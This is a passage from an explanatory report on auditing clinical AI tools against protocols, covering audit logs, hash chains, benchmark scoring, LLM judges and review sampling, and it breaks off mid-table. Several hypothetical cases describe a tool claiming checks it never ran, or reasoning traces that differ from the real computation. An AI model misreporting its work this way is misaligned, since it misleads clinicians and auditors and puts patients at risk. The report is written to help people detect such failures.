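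A hospital could claim that in September, under version 3.2 of the protocol, the tool renewed lisinopril only after fetching potassium and kidney results less than 365 days old. One confirmed case like the second run would contradict this claim. Supporting it is harder because the auditor also has to know that the log includes every renewal. The auditor could check this by comparing the log with the pharmacy's list of prescriptions received.

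### What hospital systems already log

Hospital record systems keep their own audit logs, which record the account that opened or changed a patient's record and when. Noori and colleagues note that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. Reviewers can still use them to confirm or refute the queries a tool reports, as long as the tool has its own login. If it works under a physician's login, the log attributes its queries to the physician.

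Many record systems exchange data using FHIR, a standard maintained by HL7. Its format for logging events, AuditEvent, covers who did something, what data they used, where, when and why. AuditEvent builds on older standards such as ASTM E2147, which established the idea of security audit logs for healthcare, and ISO 27789, which defines the events a record system needs to log. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, drafted for the next FHIR release, requires every entry to give the type of event, the time of recording, at least one participant and the system that reported it. The patient, the outcome and the search terms of a query are optional. A reviewer of the potassium check would want those optional fields most, so the hospital would have to require them.

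HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event log it separately. The tool and the laboratory system would both record the potassium query, and a missing or conflicting entry would point to a problem. HL7 means security problems, and some vendors describe the format only in terms of security. For example, athenahealth's *Resource Profile* (2022) lists the format's typical uses as detecting intrusion attempts and monitoring for inappropriate use. But comparing the logs can also reveal a skipped check.

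A second FHIR format, Provenance, describes how a piece of data came to exist. For a renewed prescription, it could list the tool as author, the physician who verified the prescription, and the blood results and protocol used. HL7's *Resource Provenance* explains that the application creating the data prepares this record as an assertion about the data's origin, whereas systems write AuditEvents as events occur. A tool could therefore list a potassium result as a source without having fetched it, so a reviewer should check the Provenance record against the laboratory system's AuditEvents. Provenance can point to a particular version of a result, but HL7 does not require every system to keep versions.

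HL7 is also drafting a guide specifically for AI, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which would require a label on any data that AI has produced or changed. The label shows only that AI was involved. Details go in an optional Provenance record, which can hold the model's name and version, the prompts, the patient data supplied, the guideline used and the human who checked the output. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes of an August meeting, reports that the drafting team was aiming for publication for trial use and planned to test the guide in September. A hospital can already ask for the Provenance record in its contract, and probably should, because the label alone doesn't help reviewers check adherence to a protocol.

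### Making later changes visible

After a patient is harmed, somebody with access to the tool's log might be tempted to add the missing laboratory query. Chained hashes make this detectable. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, has a typical version. Each row of the log stores its position in the sequence, the hash of the row before it, and its own hash:

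hash of row *n* = SHA-256(hash of row *n* − 1, *n*, contents of row *n*)

Each row in the log for Run B holds a hash of the row before it, computed with a widely used function such as SHA-256. If someone inserts a laboratory query between the second and third rows, the original third row still holds the hash of the second row, which doesn't match the inserted row now before it. A program that recomputes the hashes from the start of the log reports the first mismatch.

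Hash chaining doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log, since that person can insert an entry and recompute every later hash. The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outside party regularly. If the vendor sends it to the hospital every night, the vendor can't rewrite yesterday's entries without producing a mismatch. Without such an arrangement, an append-only log does not "remove the operator from the trust model", as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts it. The EU AI Act's logging article does not require any of this, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

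A hash chain also preserves any false entries and omissions in the tool's original log. The log of Run B would pass a hash check because nobody altered it. Zhao therefore treats completeness separately from integrity, and would test it against a record that the agent does not write. If a hospital can have only one, an independent log is more useful than a hash chain for auditing adherence, and the hospital's laboratory system often already provides one.

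### The source-verified framework

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) gives the most detailed published design for logging clinical advice with its sources. The system would search a curated library of guidelines and studies, and a language model would write advice using only the retrieved passages, with a citation for each claim. A second model would check that the cited text supports the advice. The log would also record every update to the library, so an auditor could see which guidance was in force on a given day.

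A typical log entry would contain the time, user, session, query, patient data accessed, identifiers of the retrieved documents, an "inference chain" linking passages to claims, and an identifier for the final output. The sample entry has no field for the model version or the clinician's response. It stores patient data as hashes to protect privacy, but this may protect less than it seems to, because some data has few possible values. A potassium result, for example, has only a few dozen plausible values, and anyone could hash them all and find the match unless the system adds a secret to each value before hashing it.

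Alu and Oluwadare would make changes to log entries detectable by using a permissioned distributed ledger, a shared record that several approved institutions keep copies of. Clinical data would stay in the hospital's own storage, and only a hash of each log entry would go on the ledger. In their worked example, a clinician asks how much fluid to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline and recommends 30 mL per kilogram. But the ledger entry in this example includes the clinician's question and the retrieved passage as well as a hash. That would be a mistake in practice, because a clinician's question can identify a patient and nobody can delete it from the ledger afterwards.

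Alu and Oluwadare say they have not built or tested the system. In a later paper, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) tried logs of this general kind on 1,000 synthetic patients. The logs helped them detect a gender bias they had built into the data. They did not test whether a tool had followed a protocol, and no hospital was involved. For a hospital choosing today, MedLog's fields have more evidence behind them, and sending a nightly hash to a second party would serve much of the ledger's purpose at far less cost.

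### Who holds the log, and for how long

Vendors often run the tool on their own servers and keep the detailed log there. Noori and colleagues suggest recording calls at the gateway that a hospital's systems use to reach a model, which doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. But if the vendor's servers call the model directly, the hospital sees only what enters and leaves its own network. That includes any query to its laboratory system, but the prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version have to come from the vendor.

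Even the vendor's version number may not show whether the model has changed. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that some vendors do not disclose exact versions or guarantee that a model will stay the same. It advises researchers to record the version name, the dates of use and any known changes to the vendor's instructions, and to keep the inputs and outputs. A hospital can also run the same set of test cases every month to check for changes.

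Reviewers should expect some variation in a model's answers even if nothing has changed. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model's answers to questions about sepsis care for quality reports. Repeated runs on the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was whether the notes showed an infection. One different answer therefore doesn't prove that the vendor has updated the model, though a shift across many cases might.

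Earlier audit results may no longer apply after a known change to the system. The framework for AI dietary advice in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* requires repeating the affected tests after changes to the model, prompt, clinical guidance or retrieval system. The same rule would suit a renewal tool, but the hospital can apply it only if it logs the version of each component.

Privacy, however, is a reason to keep less, because a full log contains diagnoses, laboratory results and a record of how individual clinicians behave. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping detailed records for a shorter time than summaries. They would also let hospitals log full details for only a sample of cases once a tool is established. Sampling is reasonable for watching trends, but if a patient complains about a renewal outside the sample,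 nobody can reconstruct what happened. The full record of a lisinopril renewal is only a few lines of text, so a hospital has little reason to sample.

*aiAuthZ* describes a compromise in which the system erases the encrypted contents of old rows after a set period but keeps the rows and their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor can then confirm that the tool renewed a prescription on a certain day, but can no longer see the potassium result. The hospital should base that period on how long complaints take to arrive, which may be longer than the legal minimum.

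A complete log still doesn't explain why the tool gave its advice. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reviewer can often inspect which regions of a tissue slide an AI agent looked at and which tools it used, but that the agent's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. Any reasoning trace in the log may have the same problem. The log of Run A would look the same if the tool had ignored the potassium result, but because it records the value, 4.4 mmol/L, a reviewer can change that value and run the case again to see whether the advice changes.

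## How is a written guideline turned into criteria and scores?

A reviewer can judge the log of what a tool did only against a list of what it should have done. Guidelines and protocols seldom come as lists, so somebody has to break the prose into criteria that a reviewer can mark yes or no, and then decide how to add up the marks. These choices can change a tool's score even if the tool stays the same.

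### From prose to criteria

Suppose the lisinopril protocol began as two sentences in a hospital handbook: "Renew for stable patients with recent, satisfactory blood tests. Consider pregnancy and interactions, and refer if in doubt." A clinician would understand this, but two reviewers could disagree about almost any case. The table shows how a hospital might turn these sentences into criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criterion | Cases it applies to | Evidence |
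|---|---|---|---|
| Required step | Query the laboratory system for potassium and kidney function | Every request | The laboratory system's log |
| Order | Finish all checks before renewing | Every renewal | Time stamps |
| Prohibition | Do not renew | Patients who report a pregnancy | Stored answer and output |
| Escalation trigger | Hand the case to a clinician | Any result missing, outside limits or 365 or more days old | Stored result and output |
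| Exception | Omit the pregnancy question | Patients who cannot become pregnant | Patient record |

The third column determines the denominator. Suppose 400 of 1,000 requests come from patients who could be pregnant, and the tool asks 380 of them about pregnancy. It has passed 95% of the cases where the question applies. If the reviewer also counts the other 600 requests as passes, the score rises to 98%.

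*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for a language model to turn guidelines into criteria, and most of them would suit a human too. Each criterion should test one variable. A vague condition should be made measurable, but only if the guideline supplies the measure. If the text reads "diagnose X if Y", Y becomes the criterion and the diagnosis becomes the outcome. Each criterion should also include the full guideline sentence that supports it, so that a reviewer can use it to settle a disputed failure.

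Chen and colleagues also told the model to leave ambiguities as they were. That is right for a researcher who wants to represent a guideline faithfully, but a hospital's clinicians have to define the word "stable" before anyone can score a tool on it.

The guideline may also contain mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues used two language models in sequence to look for errors in 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines, and checked by hand what the models flagged. They found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, such as typos and inconsistencies, and a few errors that matter clinically, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions. A tool that copied a faulty formula would pass a test drawn from the same text. Whoever writes the criteria should report such errors to the guideline's publisher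 and record any correction, because otherwise the tool and the test may follow different versions.

### Decision trees

Criteria that depend on one another fit well into a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. For *MedDM*, Li, Shi and Meng (2023) made 1,202 trees from flowcharts in the medical literature. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a language model converted an American lung cancer guideline into a tree with 3,302 nodes, but no clinical expert independently verified it.

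*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system, in which a language model converted guidelines on headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer into decision trees with two types of node. A simple node checks for one feature, such as a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache, and leads straight to an action if the feature is present. A multi-criteria node requires a minimum number of features, such as two out of three for migraine. The model sometimes got the required number of features wrong and was less precise with conditions about time, so the researchers checked every tree and corrected the errors.

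To assess a patient, the system starts at the top of the tree and sends GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time about the patient's notes. Ordinary code counts the answers and chooses the branch. The system logs each question, answer and branch, so an auditor can find the node where a case went wrong.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on 323 invented patient notes. They report precision (the share of the system's referrals that were correct), recall (the share of patients needing referral whom it referred) and F1, which combines the two:

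F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CPGPrompt had perfect recall for all three guidelines, which Deng and colleagues call a critical safety feature, but the mix of cases made this easy to achieve. All 99 back-pain notes described patients who needed referral, so a program that referred everybody would also have had perfect recall. For headache, 98 of the 128 notes called for referral. Referring everybody would have produced an F1 of 0.87, compared with CPGPrompt's 0.90. CPGPrompt's precision of 0.82 implies that it referred about 21 of the 30 patients who did not need referral.

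Choosing the correct action from the guideline was harder. The F1 score, averaged over the possible actions, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. The prostate guideline relies largely on laboratory thresholds, which the model handled well. The model had more trouble with periods of time in the back-pain notes and with negative statements in the headache notes, such as "denies neurological deficits". So in a renewal protocol, a potassium limit is probably a safer criterion for a model than "no recent change in symptoms".

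CPGPrompt also tended to stop too early in the decision tree, because a mistaken yes near the top triggers an action at once. Deng and colleagues consider this caution beneficial, since the most urgent conditions come first. In a renewal tool, it would mean escalating many patients unnecessarily, and clinicians may then read each case less carefully.

The notes were easier to interpret than real ones because a language model wrote them from the same trees and, for the simplest type, was told to state the diagnosis explicitly. For example, the system had to determine whether a patient had a thunderclap headache from a note that already stated the diagnosis.

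### Adding up the answers

Reviewers mark each applicable criterion yes or no. They can then count the criteria the tool passed (item-by-item scoring) or count only the cases in which it passed every applicable criterion (all-or-none scoring). As the first section showed, the two methods can give very different results.

The difference grows with the number of criteria. Suppose a case involves 50 checks, and the tool passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all of them is

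0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so only about 36% of cases are free of errors. With the four lisinopril checks, the figure would be 92%. For the tool to pass all 50 checks in 95% of cases, it would have to pass each one about 99.9% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent. If the connection to the laboratory system breaks for an afternoon, the tool may fail several checks in the same cases. If all the failures fall in the same 2% of cases, a tool that averages 98% over 50 checks also has an all-or-none score (the share of cases that pass every check) of 98%. Reviewers should therefore ask a vendor that quotes only the average for the results by case.

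Item scores show which step needs fixing, and all-or-none scores show how many patients received everything the protocol requires. Neither reflects how much a step matters. Under all-or-none scoring, failing to confirm the dose counts the same as renewing the drug for a pregnant woman. Reviewers should therefore count breaches of hard stops separately, outside any average, and a hospital may reasonably suspend the tool after a single breach.

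### Scoring only the final answer

Scoring only the conclusion takes less work than scoring each step. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 55 decision trees from American guidelines on 17 cancers. Language models wrote a patient case for each route through a tree and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the tree's possible endpoints as the options. A quality filter kept 7,747 of the 16,000 questions. GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models tested, and all the models trained specially for medicine did poorly.

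This format tests only whether the answer matches the guideline, and sometimes the question contains the answer. In Li and colleagues' published example, the case description includes a plan to use arsenic trioxide for consolidation therapy. The question is what the next step in consolidation therapy should be, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide consolidation.

To filter the questions, six experts rated 500 for clinical quality, and a model trained on their ratings scored the other 15,500. Li and colleagues also left out trees that contained loops. Many protocols have loops, such as an instruction to repeat a potassium test in two weeks and reassess.

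### Scoring the path

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called MEGA-CDP to score the steps as well as the answer. They collected 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese, published between 2020 and 2025, and excluded those made up mainly of flowcharts. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions. Every route from the first question to a conclusion became a reference pathway. There were 42,353 pathways, with a median of six questions each. For each pathway, a language model then wrote a patient case containing the facts needed to follow it, under instructions to add nothing else.

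The researchers inspected material from 500 of the guidelines, using a language model and human reviewers. They found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the cases. For the main experiment they gave 16 models 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines, in two settings:

- *Single-turn*: the model receives the guideline and the complete case, then writes out its steps and a conclusion.
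- *Multi-turn*: the model receives the guideline and the purpose of the consultation, and has to question a simulated patient, who answers only yes or no. The model's questions count as its steps.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every step the model gave with every step in the reference pathway. It rates each pair from 1 (unrelated or contradictory) to 5 (the same decision, with the same logic). The researchers average five ratings and rescale the result to a consistency score between 0 and 1. If *C(i, j)* is the score for reference step *i* and model step *j*, the distance between them is

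*D(i, j)* = 1 − *C(i, j)*

The next task is to line up two lists that may differ in length. Dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences, does this by forming pairs of steps. The first pair must contain the first step of each list, and the last pair must contain the last step of each. From one pair to the next, the method moves forward by one step in either list or both, and it never moves backwards or skips a step. One step can therefore belong to several pairs. Of all the alignments that satisfy these rules, the method chooses one with the smallest total distance. The pathway consistency cost (PCC) is that total divided by the number of pairs, *K*:

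PCC = (1/*K*) × Σ *D(i, j)*, summed over the *K* pairs

A cost of 0 means that every pair matched perfectly, and a cost of 1 means that none matched at all.

The lisinopril protocol can serve as a four-step pathway. Suppose the tool skips the first step, confirming the dose, and does the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance be 0 for a match and 1 for anything else.

| Reference step | Tool's step 1: blood results | Tool's step 2: pregnancy | Tool's step 3: interactions |
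|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Blood results | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Pregnancy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Interactions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The alignment has to start in the top left corner, which pairs the dose check with the blood results and adds 1 to the total. It then moves down through the three zeros. Dividing the total of 1 by the four pairs gives a PCC of 0.25. The PCC would be the same whether the missing first step were trivial, such as confirming which pharmacy the patient prefers, or vital, such as asking about pregnancy.

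Other departures get odder scores. A tool that does all four checks but adds a sensible fifth among them, such as asking about side effects, gets a penalty of 0.20. A tool that does all four but swaps the first two gets 0.40 or 0.50, depending on which of several equally good alignments the program picks. The protocol sets no order for these checks, yet swapping two of them brings a larger penalty than omitting the blood test.

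The order of the steps in MEGA-CDP's reference pathways can be arbitrary too. When a guideline requires several criteria together, Chen and colleagues instruct GPT-5.2 to put them one after another in the tree. The resulting order becomes the reference, and a model that applies the same criteria in a different order can lose marks. They acknowledge that their pathways do not cover every clinical workflow. A hospital that borrows the method should specify which steps have a fixed order and ignore the order of the rest when scoring.

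### What the models scored

The table gives results for seven of the 16 models. Lower costs are better.

| Model | Single-turn cost | Single-turn accuracy | Multi-turn cost | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.41% | 63.06% | 67.43% | 23.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.42% | 75.38% | 55.92% | 45.40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.23% | 75.81% | 63.66% | 26.64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.61% | 65.14% | 65.32% | 28.73% |
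| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.71% | 62.10% | 61.04% | 25.58% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 42.35% | 66.69% | 68.27% | 35.10% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 46.56% | 57.56% | 91.73% | 4.07% |

In the single-turn setting, Qwen3-235B reached the right conclusion most often, but its steps matched the reference much less closely than those of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost of all and was wrong in more than a third of cases. Across all 16 models, the correlation between cost and accuracy works out at only about −0.24, so a hospital that knows one of these scores can say little about the other. (The steps are a reasoning trace, so they may not have produced the conclusion.)

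All the models did far worse when they had to question the patient. Average accuracy fell by 40.51 percentage points, to about 25%, and the average cost rose by 26.98 points. Some of this was because models failed to keep to the required format. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, for example, completed only 24% of its dialogues. The simulated patient may also have contributed. If a model asks about something that isn't in the case, the language model playing the patient has to invent a plausible answer. That answer could lead the model down a branch of the guideline that isn't in the reference pathway, and the model would then lose marks for following the guideline correctly.

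To test the cost as a measure, Chen and colleagues showed people 200 pairs of model pathways and asked which of each pair was closer to the reference. The cost matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the cost tracks resemblance to the reference, but it doesn't show that the reference is the only acceptable route or that the closer pathway is safer for the patient.

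The ranking can also depend on the formula. Chen and colleagues tried an alternative that finds the longest sequence of reference steps the model covered in the right order, without penalising extra steps in between. In the multi-turn setting, Baichuan-M3 ranks eleventh of 16 under the original formula and first under the alternative, probably because it generates many questions, including most of the right ones. The alternative seems better for a renewal tool, because an extra question takes the patient a few seconds, while a missing one could cause harm.

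*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports later results on MEGA-CDP and divides the work differently. A language model reads the case and fills in the facts, ordinary code follows the branches of the guideline, and the model writes up the result. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method agreed with the reference conclusion 96.29% of the time, compared with 83.17% when the model followed the guideline by itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, agreement rose from 74.31% to 92.24%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Chen and colleagues reported an accuracy of only 60.94% for the same Qwen3-8B.

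Fixed rules do not help if the facts they are applied to are wrong. On a separate set of 1,000 lung cancer cases, Lu and colleagues had the model extract the findings and the code calculate the stage. The exact stage was right in 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. That was more than double what most other methods achieved, but far too low for clinical use. A hospital that moves its protocol into code still has to audit how accurately the tool extracts findings from the record.

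Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rules, but did not test either as an adviser. Scores for GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-235B therefore poorly predict how a tool built on a newer model would behave. The weaknesses in the scoring would remain even if every newer model scored higher.

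### Does the model raise the recommendation unprompted?

In most consultations, nobody gives the model a guideline to follow. The adherence test in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, whose 1-or-0 marking was described in the first section, is closer to this ordinary use. The benchmark, CPGBench, draws 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published in nine countries or regions and by two international bodies. For each recommendation, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient.

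The researchers used these conversations for three measurements on eight models:

- *Detection*: shown the whole conversation, the model picked out the recommendation in 71.1% to 89.6% of cases.
- *Title*: it named the guideline that the recommendation came from in 3.6% to 29.7% of cases.
- *Adherence*: shown the conversation only up to the point where the doctor applied the recommendation, the model included it in its next reply in 21.8% to 63.2% of cases.

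The researchers interpret the difference between detection and adherence scores as a gap between knowing a guideline and applying it, but part of the difference comes from how the tests are designed. In the detection test, the text includes the recommendation, so a model can find it by reading carefully. In the adherence test, the model must produce one particular recommendation in a single reply. A model that first asked a sensible question, or gave different but correct advice, would score 0.

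A language model identified 6,632 urgent recommendations, whose omission could cause severe harm within hours or days. Worryingly, all eight models adhered to these less often than to the full set, even though they detected them more often. Adherence fell from 63.2% to 61.3% for GPT-5, the best model on this measure, and from 21.8% to 16.7% for Llama 3 8B, the weakest.

The low scores for titles are a good reason to rely on the retrieved passages in the log rather than on citations a model produces from memory.

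CPGBench is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a tool. Its developers point out that a missed recommendation shows at least one situation in which the model fails, but a success in one invented conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the rates are out of date. Invented cases also leave out much of the mess in real records, so hospitals need the reviews of real patients' records described in the next section.

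### Can a language model do the marking?

MEGA-CDP and CPGBench rely on LLM judges because no team of clinicians could mark hundreds of thousands of answers. Reviewers therefore need to know how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors make scores too high or too low.

CPGBench reports agreement between its judge, GPT-4o, and human markers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.84 for detection, 0.70 for adherence and 0.62 for titles. The human markers were clinicians or postgraduate medical students, who checked the judge's marks on 600 responses for each task. The 56 clinicians mentioned in the abstract instead rated the quality of 1,500 of the conversations.

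The kappa values also leave out the hardest cases. The human markers could give half a mark, but the judge could give only 0 or 1. The researchers calculated kappa only from the responses that the humans marked 0 or 1. The humans gave half marks for adherence to about 44% of the responses, and the judge gave 1 to 43% of those and 0 to the rest. Counting partial adherence as a pass rather than a fail could therefore raise the adherence rate in this sample by about 44 percentage points, far more than the judge's outright errors could change it.

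In one borderline case, a guideline recommended tebentafusp, a specific immunotherapy, for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o, the tested model, wrote that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option. The judge marked this answer as adherent, although a patient could not have learned the drug's name from it.

Judges also differ in severity. GPT-5.4's single-turn cost in MEGA-CDP is 28.41% when GPT-5.4 Mini is the judge, but 18.49% when Qwen3-8B is. GPT-5.4 has the lowest cost with both judges, so it is less likely that it came first only because a model from the same company marked it. But a contract that required "a cost below 25%" would have to name the judge, because GPT-5.4 would pass with Qwen3-8B and fail with GPT-5.4 Mini.

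Even an accurate judge can overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a tool makes an unsupported claim in 20 of 1,000 renewals, such as writing "kidney function reviewed" without having run a query. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound renewals will flag 18 real failures and 49 false ones. The apparent failure rate is then 6.7%, while the true rate is 2%.

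A simple program can detect this failure by searching the laboratory system's log for the query, so the hospital doesn't need a language model for it. Language-model judges are better kept for criteria that depend on the meaning of text, such as whether the tool explained to the patient why it was escalating the case. Clinicians should first mark a set of the hospital's own cases, so that the hospital can measure the judge's errors on each criterion. Afterwards a person should read every case the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, because the two failures it missed in this example were among the cases it passed.

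## How do reviewers audit advice given to real patients?

Once a hospital has turned its protocol into criteria, it has to apply them to its own patients' cases. In a full audit, the tool first runs silently. Reviewers then choose a sample of cases, judge each one twice, settle their disagreements and sort the failures by harm. The hospital corrects the cause of the failures and audits again.

Published examples of the whole cycle are hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine use. The audits that hospitals and clinics published in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover one or two stages.

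### Running the tool silently

During silent running, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the tool receives live cases and records its advice, but nobody caring for the patient sees it. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this stage has received less attention than the development before it and the clinical evaluations after it.

A physician would handle each renewal request as usual while the lisinopril tool recorded what it would have done. Reviewers could then compare the tool's log with the protocol before any patient depended on the tool. They might discover that the tool never finds one clinic's potassium results because the clinic stores them under a different code.

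*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS trust ran a chest X-ray tool in shadow mode, in which a tool logs its output without showing it to clinicians. Staff reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to configure the tool and to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on a language-model tool that also ran in shadow mode at Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics. Shadow-mode records also show what clinicians do without the advice, which a hospital can no longer record once every clinician has the tool.

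*High Time for Pathology AI* lists what silent running can test, including accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed and compatibility with the hospital's data. A silent run can't show whether the tool saves pathologists time or changes their decisions. It also can't fully test a renewal tool, because the protocol requires the tool to ask about pregnancy and a silent tool can't ask the patient anything. The hospital would have to take the answer from the physician's notes or test that step separately.

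No agreed standard sets how long silent running should last or what it should include. Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is writing guidance, and its lead wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until there is a standard, a hospital would do better to set the length in cases rather than weeks, and to include enough patients who should trigger a hard stop.

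Other approvals before launch don't replace this stage. Duke University's health system spent January to April 2026 on a security review of Scout, a language-model tool that searches patient records. Testers tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working on another's. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) explains that Duke separately assessed whether the clinical content was correct. The committee that oversees decision support at Duke gave its confirmation on 27 April, after limited access had already spread to the cancer centre, the transplant centre and hospital medicine.

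### Choosing which cases to read

After launch, reviewers can rarely read all the advice a tool gives. They can sample cases at random, sample more heavily from the dangerous ones, or investigate only after something goes wrong.

| Sample | Best use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating how often the tool fails overall | Rare situations, including many hard stops |
| Risk-weighted | Testing the steps that protect patients most | Failures in cases that look safe |
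| Incident-triggered | Finding the cause of a known problem | Failures that nobody noticed |

Suppose the lisinopril tool handles 10,000 requests a year, and 30 come from patients who report a pregnancy. A random sample of 250 has a 47% chance of containing none of them. The reviewers could then report excellent results without seeing the hard stop tested, so they should read all 30 requests.

A risk-weighted sample gives a misleading overall rate unless the reviewers correct for the way they chose it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests are high-risk. The reviewers read 200 of those and find 10 failures (5%), then read 200 of the other 9,500 and find two (1%). Simply pooling the results gives 12 failures in 400, or 3%. But the high-risk group is only a twentieth of the total, so the estimate for all requests is

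(0.05 × 500 + 0.01 × 9,500) / 10,000 = 1.2%

An audit of risky cases can also miss failures because of how it defines risk. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version of the tool at 16 Penda clinics. This version marks its advice green, yellow or red, with red the most serious. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and rated 4.2% of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The panel found the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The sample is sensible for checking whether red alerts are sound, but it contains no cases in which the tool showed green for a dangerous plan.

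Incident-triggered reviews depend on somebody noticing the problem. In the Bern intensive care unit, clinicians complained that the organ-failure model sounded many alarms just after admission. Noori and colleagues checked the log and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The log also showed the fault described earlier, in which the predicted risk fell as laboratory results got older. No clinician had reported this fault, because a falling risk score doesn't trigger an alarm.

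A hospital needs all three samples and should report them separately. It can take a random sample every month, add every case that reaches a hard stop, and investigate every complaint. Noori and colleagues suggest logging in more detail after a major update, which is also a good time to enlarge the random sample.

### How many cases are enough?

Reviewers who find no failures have not shown that the tool never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

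(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases read, no failures found | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. For a tool that issues 10,000 renewals a year, a clean sample of 250 is compatible with up to about 120 failures a year. One failure in the 250 raises the bound to about 1.9%. A regulator that sets a pass mark, as Utah has done, therefore has to specify the number of cases as well as the percentage.

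The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers catch every failure in it. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 250 clean cases is 1.5% instead of 1.2%. It also assumes that cases fail independently. If the laboratory connection breaks for one afternoon and the sample includes no case from that afternoon, reviewers will see nothing wrong.

Some published reviews are too small to support much of a conclusion. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* describes a chart review of 20 cases in which a language model gave guideline-based recommendations. The model's explanations contained errors or omissions in six cases (30%), and the problem was clinically significant in three (15%). The 95% confidence interval for the clinically significant rate runs from about 3%, which a hospital would probably accept, to about 38%, which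 it would probably reject.

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, tested a chatbot that finds passages in a London hospital's own guidelines. The hospital approved the work as a clinical service audit, but the seven participating doctors used set questions and invented scenarios instead of real patients' cases. On the set questions, they reported one major omission in 39 ratings, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. In an earlier automatic test on the same guidelines, the chatbot missed no relevant lines. The results may differ because the automatic scores came from five runs of the model, while the doctors rated single runs, which is also what a doctor using the chatbot on a ward would get.

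### Two reviewers, and how to measure their agreement

In independent double review, two clinicians judge each case against the same criteria without seeing each other's ratings. Ideally, each decides what the protocol requires before reading the tool's advice, since seeing the advice first can lead them to defer to it.

Percentage agreement is easy to calculate but often makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose the lisinopril tool and a physician each judge the same 1,000 requests. Each approves 900, and they agree on 910.

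| | Physician approves | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool approves | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Tool rejects | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

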